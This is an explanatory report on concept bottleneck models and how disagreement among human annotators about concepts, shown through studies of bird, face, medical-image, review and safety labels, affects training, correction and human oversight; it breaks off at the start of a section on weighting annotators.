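# Annotator disagreement in concept bottleneck models and what it means for human oversight

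## How a concept bottleneck model works and where human labels enter

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that works in two stages. It first predicts attributes that people have names for, such as "black wing" or "curved beak" in a photograph of a bird. It then predicts the final label, here the species, from those attributes alone. The attributes are the model's concepts, and the layer that holds them is the bottleneck, because all the information the model uses from the photograph has to pass through it. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its present form, though it notes that researchers had built similar systems for recognising faces and animals by 2009. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, counted two papers from 2020 and 50 from 2025.

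A CBM is attractive for human oversight because it gives a person an intermediate step to check, whereas an ordinary image classifier goes straight from pixels to species. The model learns concepts such as "curved beak" from images labelled by human annotators, who often label the same concept differently in the same image. When they do, it is unclear what the model has learned as "curved beak" and what a person is checking when they read the concept's score.

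### From a photograph to a species

The model is y = f(g(x)), where x is the image and y is the species. The concept predictor g turns the image into one score per concept, and the label predictor f turns those scores into a species. For their bird model, Koh and colleagues used a large image-recognition network as g and resized one of its layers to give one output per concept. Their f is a single linear layer with a weight for every pairing of concept and species. It adds up the weighted scores for each species and outputs the species with the highest total.

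Take a photograph of a raven. Suppose g gives "black wing" a score of 0.97, "black beak" 0.95, "medium-sized" 0.7 and "large" 0.2. Crows and ravens are both black with black beaks, so size decides between them, and f outputs "crow". The answer is wrong, but anyone who reads the scores can find the reason. (The scores are invented; the pair of birds comes from Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*.)

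To train such a model, a developer needs images with both concept and species labels. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using these labels.

- Independent training fits the two parts separately. The concept predictor g learns to match the human concept labels, and f learns to predict species from those same human labels. Only at test time does f receive g's scores.
- Sequential training fits g first, in the same way, and then fits f on g's scores, mistakes included.
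- Joint training fits both at once by minimising (species loss) + λ × (concept loss), where λ sets how much the human concept labels count. With λ near zero the result is an ordinary classifier.

On birds, the independent model misclassified 24.0% of test images, the sequential model 24.3% and the joint model 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. On a second task, grading arthritis in knee x-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential and joint models were slightly more accurate than the ordinary network. However, joint training lets the species loss adjust the concept scores, so "black wing" can drift from what annotators meant by it when that helps to identify the species.

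### Correcting a concept

An intervention is a correction to a concept score at test time. A person looks at the raven photograph, sees that the model has scored the bird as medium-sized, and changes that value to "large". The label predictor f then recomputes the species from the corrected scores, and the output changes to "raven". This requires no retraining, and the second calculation does not use g.

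Many bird concepts are alternatives to one another, so Koh and colleagues corrected them in groups, with one answer about wing colour setting every wing-colour concept. In their sequential and joint bird models, f receives raw scores instead of probabilities, and no raw score naturally means "yes". They therefore used the 95th percentile of each concept's scores in training for "present" and the 5th for "absent". Corrections worked better on the independent model, whose f had learned from yes/no labels, and Koh and colleagues suspected that this was partly because of the makeshift percentiles.

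A program, not a person, made these corrections by looking up the recorded concept value and inserting it, an arrangement that researchers call an oracle. Correcting just two concepts this way cut the typical error on knee x-rays from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a severity scale of 0 to 3. But in one jointly trained knee model with a very small λ, inserting the recorded values made predictions slightly worse, because the scores had moved too far from the concepts they were named after. The oracle's answers are also human labels, and for most of the knee concepts the "true" value was a single radiologist's reading. Koh and colleagues call their bird results optimistic because the results assume that experts identify concepts without mistakes. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) challenged that assumption in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*.

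Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed the concept embedding model (CEM) for tasks where the named concepts are not enough to determine the final label. It represents each concept with two learned vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and passes f a mixture of the two, weighted by the predicted probability p. An intervention sets p to 1 or 0. For example, changing p from 0.1 to 1 replaces a mixture that is 90% "absent" with the "present" vector alone.

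*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) reduces the case for all these models to two promises: a person can inspect a decision through the concepts that produced it, and can correct the decision by correcting the concepts. Knab and colleagues add a benefit for developers, who can tell whether a wrong answer came from misread concepts or from bad reasoning over correct ones. Both promises assume that the model's concept of, say, "large" matches the person's, and Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) raised early doubts about that in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*.

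### The bird benchmark

The standard image dataset for this research is Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, or CUB, described by Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. They gathered 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species from the photo-sharing site Flickr and drew up 312 yes/no attributes with the help of an online tool for identifying birds. The attributes fall into 28 groups, and belly colour alone has 15 choices. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled the images. Five workers marked the position of each body part in each image, but only one worker, who was not a bird expert, labelled its attributes. Workers also recorded how sure they were by choosing "not visible", "guessing", "probably" or "definitely".

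Wah and colleagues warned at the time that attributes suffer from "a larger degree of annotation error and user subjectivity" than species labels. Koh and colleagues found that, for the same species, some workers had marked a red belly and others a rufous (reddish-brown) one. They replaced the individual answers with a majority vote for each species and kept the 112 attributes still present in at least ten species after the vote. Most later work uses those 112.

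Because only one worker labelled each image in CUB, no two people answered the same attribute question about the same photograph. According to Collins and colleagues, the dataset also does not record which worker labelled what, so nobody can tell the strict labellers from the lenient ones. Researchers therefore need new labels to measure directly how often people disagree about the concepts in the field's main benchmark.

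### Error, uncertainty and disagreement

Suppose the recorded answer for "red belly" looks wrong for a photograph. The worker may have seen a red belly but clicked the wrong box. That would be a random error, and a second attempt would probably fix it.

The worker may also have been unsure. Statisticians call uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from the image itself, for example because the bird has its back to the camera, and expertise can't remove it. They call it epistemic when it comes from a lack of knowledge. A worker who doesn't know where red stops and rufous starts, for example, would be helped by a field guide. If the form accepts only yes or no, the label looks confident in both cases.

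Annotators can also disagree with each other consistently. One person calls a bird's belly red, another calls it rufous, and each would give the same answer tomorrow. This disagreement is systematic, so it does not average out as slips do. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, objects to treating such differences as noise because doing so assumes a single correct answer that may not exist. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reserves the word "error" for labels that people give for invalid reasons, such as carelessness or misread instructions.

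A consistent answer can still be wrong, however. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an annotator without medical knowledge who twice marks a true claim about vitamin D as false. It distinguishes this case from that of two people who consistently apply different thresholds for what counts as offensive. Both cases produce systematic disagreement, but training the annotator would fix only the first.

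Chew and colleagues also tried to separate these sources in real data. Four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from the other in 500 sentence pairs, then reviewed their own and each other's answers two months later. When the researchers counted departures from the consensus as errors, error rates varied more between sentence pairs than between annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on a log-odds scale). When they counted only answers that annotators later rejected as their own mistakes, the standard deviation fell to 0.05 for sentence pairs and rose to 1.19 for annotators. Four annotators are too few to trust the exact figures, but whether errors seemed to come from the sentence pairs or the annotators depended heavily on how the researchers defined an error.

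Single yes/no answers cannot show why annotators disagree. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove this in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* for preference data, where people choose between two options, but the mathematics carries over to any forced binary label. If half of all answers to "red belly?" are yes, everyone may be answering at random, annotators may be evenly split between two firm opinions, or everyone may want to say "can't tell" and be picking at random because the form does not allow that answer. All three situations produce the same data, however many people answer.

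Two changes to the form would tell them apart. One is to ask the same person twice. Saravanan and colleagues define persistent disagreement, τ, as the variance between annotators in their average answer (coding yes as +1 and no as −1), and show that

(disagreement rate between two people) − (disagreement rate of one person with themselves) = τ/2.

If annotators split into two equal camps and never change their answers, two random people disagree half the time and nobody disagrees with themselves, so the gap is one half and τ is 1. If answers are random, both rates are one half and the gap is zero. The gap is also zero for the coin-flippers, so the other change, a "can't tell" option, is also needed. CUB's certainty scale includes something like that option, but the dataset has no repeated answers from the same person.

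### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of images on which two annotators give the same label. For rare attributes, it makes annotators look more consistent than they are. Suppose two annotators each mark an attribute as present in 5% of images, and their labels match on 92% of images. If each had assigned those labels at random, both would say "present" on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of images and "absent" on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%, so they would agree on 90.5% by chance.

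Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, give the formula as

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.16. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, so 92% agreement is only a little better than chance. This is because each annotator marks the concept as present in five of 100 images, but only one image is marked by both.

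Critics of kappa object that it can be very low despite high agreement when nearly everything belongs in one category. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials by whether they randomised individuals or communities. Almost all the trials randomised individuals. Agreement was 84%, but kappa was 0.04. They recommend using Gwet's AC1 instead, which was 0.88 on the same data.

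For the rare bird attribute, AC1 would be about 0.91, which looks excellent but is little help in judging whether a "present" label can be trusted. It is better to report agreement on "present" and "absent" separately, a practice Shankar and Bangdiwala trace to earlier work by Cicchetti and Feinstein. In the example, agreement is 20% on "present" and 96% on "absent". The difference matters for CBMs because most concepts are absent from most images. Among the 112 bird concepts, "absent" labels outnumber "present" ones by about nine to one.

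### Two points of entry

Human judgment enters a CBM at two points. Before training, annotators supply the concept labels that define what g should detect. At test time, a person overrules a predicted concept, and f uses the new value as if it were correct. These are usually different people, and nothing in the design checks that they use a word like "rufous" in the same way.

The rest of this report follows the labels in the order in which they act. It starts before training, with how much annotators disagree and in what patterns, how developers merge several answers into one, and how the species-wide vote on CUB affects the models that learn from it. It then covers how wrong labels affect predictions, explanations and corrections, and how the person making a correction may also be unsure or mistaken. The proposed remedies come next, and include training methods that tolerate bad labels,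 models that represent disagreement or decide when to ask a person, and AI models that do the labelling instead of people. The report ends with oversight, and how much a person can establish by inspecting and correcting concepts on which people disagree.

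## How much annotators disagree about attributes, and in what patterns

CUB has only one worker's answers for each photograph, so the most direct evidence on visual attributes comes from pictures of faces. CelebA, released in 2015, contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities, each labelled with 40 true/false attributes, such as "eyeglasses" and "oval face", that have the same form as the concepts in a CBM. CelebA's creators wrote that a professional labelling company supplied the answers, but did not describe how the company worked or estimate how consistent its answers were.

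### Two people and 1,000 faces

In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) asked two annotators to independently label all 40 attributes in the same 1,000 CelebA images. The annotators disagreed about eyeglasses in only three images, all of people with glasses on top of their heads. They disagreed about high cheekbones in 512 images, pointy noses in 490 and oval faces in 466, close to the 500 expected if both had chosen yes or no at random.

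Averaged over all 40 attributes, the two annotators gave different answers about 18% of the time. Agreement reached 95% for only 12 attributes, most of them things that are plainly there or not, such as a hat, a necktie or a mustache. For half of the attributes, agreement was 85% or less. The annotators disagreed about straight hair in 369 images, brown hair in 284, and even smiling in 141.

These percentages still make annotators look more consistent on rare attributes than they are, as in the earlier bird example. The annotators disagreed about baldness in only 18 images, but if each had marked 30 faces as bald, they would have had only 21 of those faces in common.

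Wu and colleagues also checked whether CelebA's own labels were consistent. CelebA's images come from the web, where the same photograph often appears on several sites, so the dataset contains copies that differ only in brightness or other edits. The researchers used a face-recognition program to find likely copies, inspected them by eye, and kept 5,068 pairs. Both pictures in a pair should have the same labels, but the labels for "eyeglasses" conflicted in 10 pairs and those for "pointy nose" in 860.

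To account for how rare each attribute is, the researchers divided the number of conflicting pairs by the number expected from random labelling at the same overall frequency. This ratio equals one minus kappa, so it is 0 for perfectly consistent labels and 1 for random ones. It was 0.005 for "male" and 0.425 for "pointy nose", the highest of the facial attributes.

"High cheekbones" scored 0.136, equivalent to a kappa of 0.86, which is a good result for an attribute on which the two annotators had done no better than chance. Perhaps the company's workers had a consistent rule that the two annotators did not share, or perhaps one worker labelled both copies of each picture and repeated a personal judgment. Either way, someone who reads a CBM's score for "high cheekbones" cannot assume that the people who labelled the training data meant the same thing by the term as they do.

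### Wrong labels for attributes that people agree on

The 12 attributes with at least 95% agreement should have reliable labels. Wu and colleagues tested this by having two people label, for each attribute, at least 500 images that CelebA marks as having it and at least 500 that it marks as lacking it. The two people reconsidered the images they disagreed on until they reached a joint answer, which the researchers compared with the original label.

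The two annotators in the first experiment agreed on "no beard" in 966 of 1,000 images, so people can label it consistently. Yet the auditors found no beard on 39% of the faces that CelebA lists as false for "no beard", all of which should have beards. They found a beard on only 1% of the faces it lists as true. A concept predictor trained on these labels would learn what a beard looks like from faces of which about four in ten have no beard.

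Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020), in *MAAD-Face*, ran an earlier, smaller audit with three evaluators and 100 images per attribute, half labelled as having the attribute and half as lacking it. The evaluators' answers matched 85% of the CelebA labels they checked, compared with 72% for another collection, Labelled Faces in the Wild. The table compares the two audits of CelebA. The figures for the three-person audit are calculated from the accuracy and precision that Terhörst and colleagues report.

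| Attribute | "True" labels judged wrong, two-person audit | "True" labels judged wrong, three-person audit | "False" labels judged wrong, two-person audit | "False" labels judged wrong, three-person audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 3% | 8% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Bald | 43% | 32% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Wearing necklace | 56% | 20% | 5% | 8% |
| Goatee | 57% | 6% | 1% | 8% |
| No beard | 1% | 0% | 39% | 18% |
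| Mouth slightly open | 2% | 12% | 21% | 8% |

Both audits found that errors were concentrated in either the "true" or the "false" labels. For most of these attributes, it was the "true" labels, which a model depends on to learn what a rare attribute looks like. But the audits differ in how many errors they found and, for "mouth slightly open", in which labels had more. Fifty images is a small sample, but that doesn't explain the gap between 57% and 6% for goatees.

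The auditors probably applied different standards, or saw different things. Wu and colleagues showed their auditors cropped faces and counted a necklace as present only if it was visible in the crop, while whoever labelled CelebA may have seen the whole photograph. Wu and colleagues also suspect that short facial hair and loose definitions caused many of the mismatches, but they call this speculation because nobody knows how the labelling company worked. Terhörst and colleagues warn that their figures reflect three people's opinions and are only indicators. An "error rate" of this kind measures how much auditors disagree with the original labellers, and can be read as a measure of error only once someone has defined the attribute.

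People seem to disagree much less about attributes when borderline faces are removed. MAAD-Face labels 3.3 million faces using classifiers trained on CelebA and Labelled Faces in the Wild, and leaves out the roughly 20% of labels where the classifiers' confidence was low. On the labels that remained, the evaluators agreed 91% of the time, more than for either source dataset. For "attractive", they agreed on all 100 images, while Wu's two annotators had disagreed on 377 of 1,000.

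### Experts reading medical images

Specialists have years of training and written criteria, so they are a better test of whether disagreement comes only from careless or untrained workers. In *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers*, Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues (2022) had five readers examine 200 dermoscopy images, which are magnified photographs of skin lesions. About half of the lesions were melanomas, and three of the readers had more than five years' experience with dermoscopy. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two people.

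Agreement (kappa) was highest for shiny white streaks, at 0.55, and lowest for structureless brown areas, at 0.05. Most features fell between 0.3 and 0.5. Readers agreed moderately about whether a lesion's structure was asymmetric at all (0.49), and less about whether it was asymmetric along none, one or two axes (0.36). Agreement was low for some recently described features, including blue-black pigmentation (0.18), despite their clear definitions. Rodríguez-Lomba and colleagues doubt that such features are reliable enough for clinical use. Their images all came from one hospital, so the exact values may not carry over to other hospitals.

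The evidence from lung scans is more mixed. *Lung Nodule Classification Using Biomarkers, Volumetric Radiomics, and 3D CNNs* describes LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of CT scans in which four radiologists independently rated every nodule of at least 3 mm. They rated features such as roundness, sharpness of margin and spikes along the border, as well as how likely the nodule was to be cancer. In a CBM, each feature could serve as a concept and the likelihood of cancer as the final label, but a developer would first have to decide how to handle the four sets of ratings.

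In other studies of lung scans, agreement varied by attribute and by study. In *Visual discrimination of screen-detected persistent from transient subsolid nodules*, pairs of readers rated hazy nodules that were not fully solid. They agreed on the type of nodule 81% of the time, on its margin 64% and on the appearance of the hazy part 53%. But three radiologists in *Density homogeneity as a crucial CT indicator* reached a kappa of 0.77 on whether a nodule had a lobed outline and at least 0.80 on nine other features.

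The results probably differ because the second group looked at small solid nodules. *Verification of the eighth edition of the UICC‐TNM classification* reports that readers agree well about solid nodules and disagree mostly about partly or wholly hazy ones. Earlier studies found mean kappas from 0.51 to 0.87 for separating purely hazy nodules from partly solid ones. How much experts disagree about a concept therefore depends on which cases the developer collects.

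The radiologists who looked at solid nodules also judged twice whether each nodule was uniformly dense. They agreed more with their own earlier answers (kappas of 0.93 to 0.95) than with each other (0.85). By the reasoning of Saravanan and colleagues, part of their disagreement was persistent. The three radiologists disagreed about 179 nodules and settled them by discussion, recording 109 as uneven and 70 as uniform. Training a model on the final labels would discard the information that these cases were disputed.

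Observers can agree on a high percentage of cases even when their agreement beyond chance, measured by kappa, is poor. In *Interobserver variability in high-resolution CT of the lungs*, two observers noted the patterns they saw in 126 examinations. They agreed about one uncommon type of small nodule in 94% of examinations, but kappa was 0.44. For fine lines deep within the lung tissue, agreement was 80% and kappa was 0.28. Kappa was 0.93 for whether a scan was normal.

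The amount and patterns of annotator disagreement cannot be measured for most of the knee x-ray concepts Koh and colleagues used, because a single radiologist supplied the readings.

### Restaurant reviews and the answer "unknown"

Annotators of text often face a concept that the writer never mentioned. CEBaB, a dataset of restaurant reviews, labels these cases separately. To build it, Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) started from 2,299 real reviews and paid workers to rewrite them so that only one aspect changed, such as the food becoming bad, which gave 15,089 texts. Five workers then judged whether each text was positive or negative about an aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise), or chose "can't tell", which the dataset records as "unknown".

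A label counts as the majority label if at least three of the five workers chose it. About 1.4% of the aspect labels have no majority, compared with 12% of the overall ratings, which run from one to five stars. Splits are also more likely with five options than with the three used for aspects. People therefore seem to agree more about whether a reviewer liked the food than about facial features or skin lesions.

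CEBaB looks easier to label than ordinary reviews would be, for two reasons. First, workers wrote most of the texts on instruction, with a particular aspect in mind, and 99% of their edits received the majority label they were aiming for. Second, the majority rule hides close votes. If three workers read a remark about the food as negative, one as positive and one as neither, CEBaB's majority label is "negative". Abraham and colleagues published the full distribution of answers, so researchers can still study the close votes.

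"Unknown" is the majority label in about 37% of cases, ranging from 19% for food to 62% for noise. In most of these cases the workers probably agree, as when a review never mentions noise and all five answer "unknown". One kind of real disagreement is a split between "positive" and "negative". Another occurs when some workers read a lukewarm remark as praise and others find it too vague to call. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the second kind: "The waiter was efficient, I suppose."

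Measures of ambiguity can easily blur this distinction. Mukherjee and colleagues measure human ambiguity on CEBaB by the rate of "unknown" answers for each concept. They report that 52.2% of annotations are "unknown", a higher figure that probably reflects a different way of counting. Under their measure, a review that doesn't mention noise gets the maximum ambiguity score for that concept, even though no annotator is in doubt. To measure conflict, researchers would have to examine how the answers are spread across the three options.

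### One word, several meanings

Counting disagreements shows that people differ, but not whether they fall into groups that understand the attribute differently. In *Discovering Attribute Shades of Meaning with the Crowd*, Kovashka and Grauman (2015) tried to find such groups from the labels alone, and called each group's interpretation a "shade" of the attribute. For example, some people call a shoe "open" if the toe is open, and others if the heel is.

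The researchers chose 12 attributes of shoes and scenes, including "open", "ornate", "brown", "comfortable" and "cluttered". On average, 195 workers labelled each attribute, and each worker labelled 50 images. All workers saw the same dictionary definition, such as "having interspersed gaps, spaces, or intervals" for "open", but no example pictures. The researchers repeated three questions and dropped workers who answered them inconsistently, which removed much of the random error. They also recorded who gave each label, which CUB does not.

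Their method starts with a table that has one row per annotator and one column per image. Each cell L_ij is 1 if annotator i said the attribute was present in image j, 0 if absent, and blank if that person never saw the image. About 80% of the cells were blank. The method then gives every annotator a short list of numbers, A_i, and every image another, I_j, and chooses them so that multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results comes close to the known answers. In its simplest form, it minimises

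sum over labelled pairs of (L_ij − A_i · I_j)² + a penalty on large numbers.

Suppose each list has two entries, corresponding to "open at the toe" and "open at the heel". One annotator has the list (1, 0) and another has (0, 1). A peep-toe shoe has (1, 0), so the product is 1 for the first annotator, who calls it open, and 0 for the second, who does not. A backless clog has (0, 1), so only the second annotator calls it open. The program can infer the entries without being told about toes or heels, because people who call one peep-toe shoe open tend to call others open too. In the experiments, the lists had 50 entries, and the researchers used a version of the method that averages over many plausible solutions.

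K-means, a standard clustering method, then groups annotators whose lists are similar. To choose the number of groups, the program compares each annotator's average distance to members of the same group, a, with the average distance to other groups, b. The score (b − a) / max(a, b) is close to 1 when groups are tight and far apart. This usually gave five to ten groups per attribute.

Kovashka and Grauman then trained a classifier for each group and tested how well it predicted the labels that individual members had given to other images. For all 12 attributes, the group classifiers were more accurate than a single classifier trained on everyone's majority vote. Accuracy rose from 66.5% to 74.6% for "open" and from 56.4% to 62.8% for "ornate". The smallest gain was for "rustic", from 66.7% to 67.4%, and the average gain was about 3.4 percentage points. Group classifiers also did slightly better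 than classifiers adapted to each person separately, which suggests that some people interpret attributes in the same way and that a few labels per person are not enough to learn from.

A second test used workers' written explanations for some of their labels, which had not been given to the grouping program. The researchers measured how many different topics came up within each group. The explanations were more focused than in groups formed by clustering the images, except when there were only two groups. Two workers applied the definition of "ornate" with care but treated printed boots differently. One said a boot with a camouflage print was not ornate because the print was part of the boot and nothing had been added to it. The other called a rubber boot ornate because of its floral print.

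There is fairly good evidence that such groups exist, but weaker evidence of how common they are. Kovashka and Grauman picked attributes that they expected to have several meanings. They also limited their program to solutions with two or more groups, which ruled out finding that everyone meant the same thing. They think concrete parts, such as those listed in field guides, are less likely to have several meanings, which would make this less of a problem for CUB. But "brown" split into a chocolate shade and a more golden one, and many of CUB's attributes are colours.

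These differences may also carry over from one attribute to another. A related program predicted how people would label an attribute they had not labelled, using their answers on other attributes and other people's answers on this one. It was right 83% of the time for shoes and 77% for scenes. The researchers compare this with 50% for guessing, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy came from the person's own answers and how much from other people's, such as which shoes most of them call formal.

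### When the label depends on values

Most people care little about what "open" means, but annotators also label text for qualities such as offensiveness or safety, on which they may hold firm views. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates three sources of disagreement about safety: annotators may misunderstand the task, the written policy may be ambiguous, or people may have different values.

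To tell these apart, the researchers built a small concept bottleneck model for each annotator. A language model first records which concepts appear in a conversation, such as "user: asks for advice" or "model: changing the subject". A program then learns a rule that reproduces that annotator's labels from those concepts, in the form "unsafe if A and B are present, or if C is present". Because every annotator's rule draws on the same concepts, the researchers can list the conditions that are in one person's rule but not another's.

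They first tested this on simulated annotators whose views they knew. They instructed a language model to label text as an annotator who considers weapons safe, and then as one who considers drugs safe. As expected, the learned rules relied on drug-related concepts in the first case and weapon-related concepts in the second.

The researchers then studied human raters using DICES, a dataset in which 123 raters each judged whether a chatbot's responses were safe in the same 350 conversations. Some raters marked a conversation unsafe whenever the user wrote something harmful, even if the chatbot responded well. The researchers classify this as a misunderstanding of the task. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, or when it asked friendly follow-up questions about a harmful topic. The safety experts who supplied the reference labels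 had marked these responses safe, but the policy was unclear about such cases.

Some disagreements were between demographic groups. In one conversation, the user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied kindly and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to consider this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which could pass for medical advice. Raters with a college education marked it unsafe, while those with a high school education or less marked it safe. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups considered some conversations unsafe that the overall majority considered safe. A majority vote would remove those judgments from the training data.

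These rules are best read as hypotheses about why people disagree. With only 350 conversations, several different rules can fit the same labels, and the researchers found that some apparent differences between groups were two ways of describing the same judgments. A rater who marks a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote may have misread the instructions, or may believe that the whole exchange is what matters. The labels would be the same in both cases, so finding out which is true would require talking to the rater. Oesterling and colleagues also stress that they do not claim demographic identity causes anyone's views on safety.

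### Five causes, and what better instructions can do

These studies suggest five causes of disagreement: visibility, vague definitions, different thresholds, expertise and values. The causes often occur together, but better instructions affect them differently.

Sometimes the evidence isn't visible, as when a microphone hides the mouth or the crop cuts off the necklace. In CUB, a label shared by a whole species can describe a part that the photograph doesn't show. Instructions can still stop people from guessing in such cases. When Wu and colleagues cleaned the labels for "mouth slightly open", they added the value "information not visible" and used it for 797 images. "Unknown" serves a similar purpose in CEBaB.

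Vague definitions are the easiest cause to fix. One more sentence in the instructions would settle most disputes over eyeglasses on top of the head, or over whether a scarf counts as a hat. For "mouth slightly open", Wu and colleagues ruled that a mouth with a straw or cigarette between the lips counts as open. But applying such rules takes work. Cleaning this one attribute involved checking 60,858 images by hand, and in some cases nobody could tell whether the lips were touching.

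Annotators can also understand a definition the same way but draw the line in different places. Noses vary continuously from blunt to pointy, so a yes/no label requires a cut-off. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, found that a classifier's cut-off falls where there are many images when an attribute lies on a spectrum, and where there are few when the attribute is clearly present or absent. By the same reasoning, two annotators who differ slightly about how pointy a nose must be will often disagree if a large share of noses lie near the cut-off.

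The shoe experiment showed that a dictionary definition does not fix this. Reference pictures that mark the cut-off should work better, although they will not settle the cases closest to it. They also lead annotators to apply the cut-off that the developer chose, and someone who later inspects the model without having seen the pictures may still use a different one.

Expertise matters most when a concept takes practice to recognise. Kovashka, Russakovsky and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision*, note that workers need training and testing before they start labelling distinctions as fine as violin versus viola. In *Interobserver agreement on line-field confocal optical coherence tomography image markers*, six people looked for ten signs of skin cancer and its precursors in detailed skin images. The three experienced readers agreed with each other more than the three novices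 did on every sign. For a sign called clefting, kappa was 0.74 among the experienced readers and 0.57 among the novices. With only three readers in each group, the size of the advantage is uncertain.

Training also has limits. Across all six readers, two signs involving the boundary between skin layers had kappas below 0.1. *Actinic keratosis metrics*, a review of ways to count patches of sun-damaged skin, describes a 2013 experiment in which twelve dermatologists examined nine patients before and after a discussion meant to build consensus. Depending on what they were counting, their agreement ranged from −0.06 to 0.54 before the discussion and from 0.12 to 0.66 after it, on a measure where 1 is perfect. The discussion helped, but even these specialists still agreed only poorly to moderately.

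When annotators disagree because their values differ, instructions can hide the disagreement without removing it. A developer can tell annotators to count changing the subject as a safe response, and their labels will then agree more. But Oesterling and colleagues point out that clarifying a policy like this often means choosing whose view should prevail. Annotators who think changing the subject is harmful will still think so, and so may the person who later has to decide whether the model is right to call a response safe.

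## How several annotators' labels are merged into one training label

Suppose five people label "red belly" in the same photograph, and three say yes and two say no. A CBM cannot normally use all five answers, because its concept loss, as given in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), compares each concept score with a single recorded value. The developer therefore needs a rule for combining the answers into one label, which is called aggregation. Most rules produce similar labels when annotators only make occasional mistakes, but when annotators systematically disagree about what counts as red, the choice of rule determines whose definition the model learns.

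### Majority vote

Majority vote counts the answers for an image and outputs the most common one. It doesn't require a record of who gave which answer. It assumes each image has one correct answer and annotators make errors independently of each other.

Under that assumption it works very well. If each of five annotators slips 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only when at least three slip on the same image. The probability of that is

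10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009,

so under 1% of the labels are wrong. With nine annotators it is under 0.1%. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (2025) studies the conditions under which majority vote gives the same labels as the best possible rule, so that nothing more complicated would help.

Now suppose that nobody slips, but 40% of the annotator pool use a narrower definition of "red" that excludes rufous. Everyone agrees about scarlet bellies and white ones. On a rufous belly, each annotator drawn from the pool has a 60% chance of saying yes, and the chance that at least three of five do so is

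10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68.

About 68% of rufous bellies therefore get the label "red" and 32% get "not red", even if the bellies look identical, because the label depends on which five people happened to be asked. If the developer asked five new people about every rufous belly, 43% of the labels would change.

More annotators would make the labels more consistent. With 25 per image, 85% of rufous bellies would count as red, and with 101, about 98% would. But the label would follow the larger group's definition even if the other 40% were the only ornithologists in the pool. If the developer had recruited from a pool where most people used the narrow definition, the same procedure would have produced "not red". Adding annotators gives a more precise estimate of which definition is popular among the people recruited, but it doesn't help determine which one is right.

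Some developers avoid the problem by dropping disputed images. Kovashka and Grauman describe this as normal practice for visual attributes when the votes are too split, and they trained their own classifiers only on labels that at least 90% of voters agreed on. With five annotators, that threshold keeps only unanimous votes. It would remove 91% of the rufous bellies in the example. The model would then learn from clear cases but still have to score unclear ones later.

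### Expert adjudication

A developer can also ask someone more qualified to settle disagreements. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) distinguishes manual tie-breaking, where a person looks only at items without a majority, from manual curation, where a person inspects and corrects the items. In both cases, the expert sees the image and the annotators' answers, then chooses the label. A developer who does this assumes that the model should learn the expert's definition and that the expert applies it consistently.

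Having an expert settle disagreements is reasonable when the annotators lack knowledge, as with the false claim about vitamin D. It is less reasonable when they have different thresholds, because the expert has a threshold too. The dermatologists and radiologists described earlier would have settled many of the same cases differently.

*Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard, 2024) compares expert labels with majority votes on 20,000 social media posts, each labelled by three people. The two matched on 96.6% of posts when labelling whether a post was sexist, but on only 84.4% when the label had to name one of 11 kinds of sexism. Experts also chose five subtle kinds, such as backhanded compliments, slightly more often than majorities did (12.0% of labels compared with 10.9%). Pandya and colleagues warn that expert labels carry the expert's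 biases.

They also asked whether the outvoted annotators had simply made mistakes. An expert reviewed 100 disputed posts from a second sexism dataset and judged 69% of the disagreements to be valid differences of opinion. One typical dispute was whether comparing women to delicate flowers is a compliment or a stereotype. The 69% is one expert's opinion, but it suggests that voting on this kind of concept discards considered judgments more often than mistakes.

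### Weighing annotators by their estimated errors

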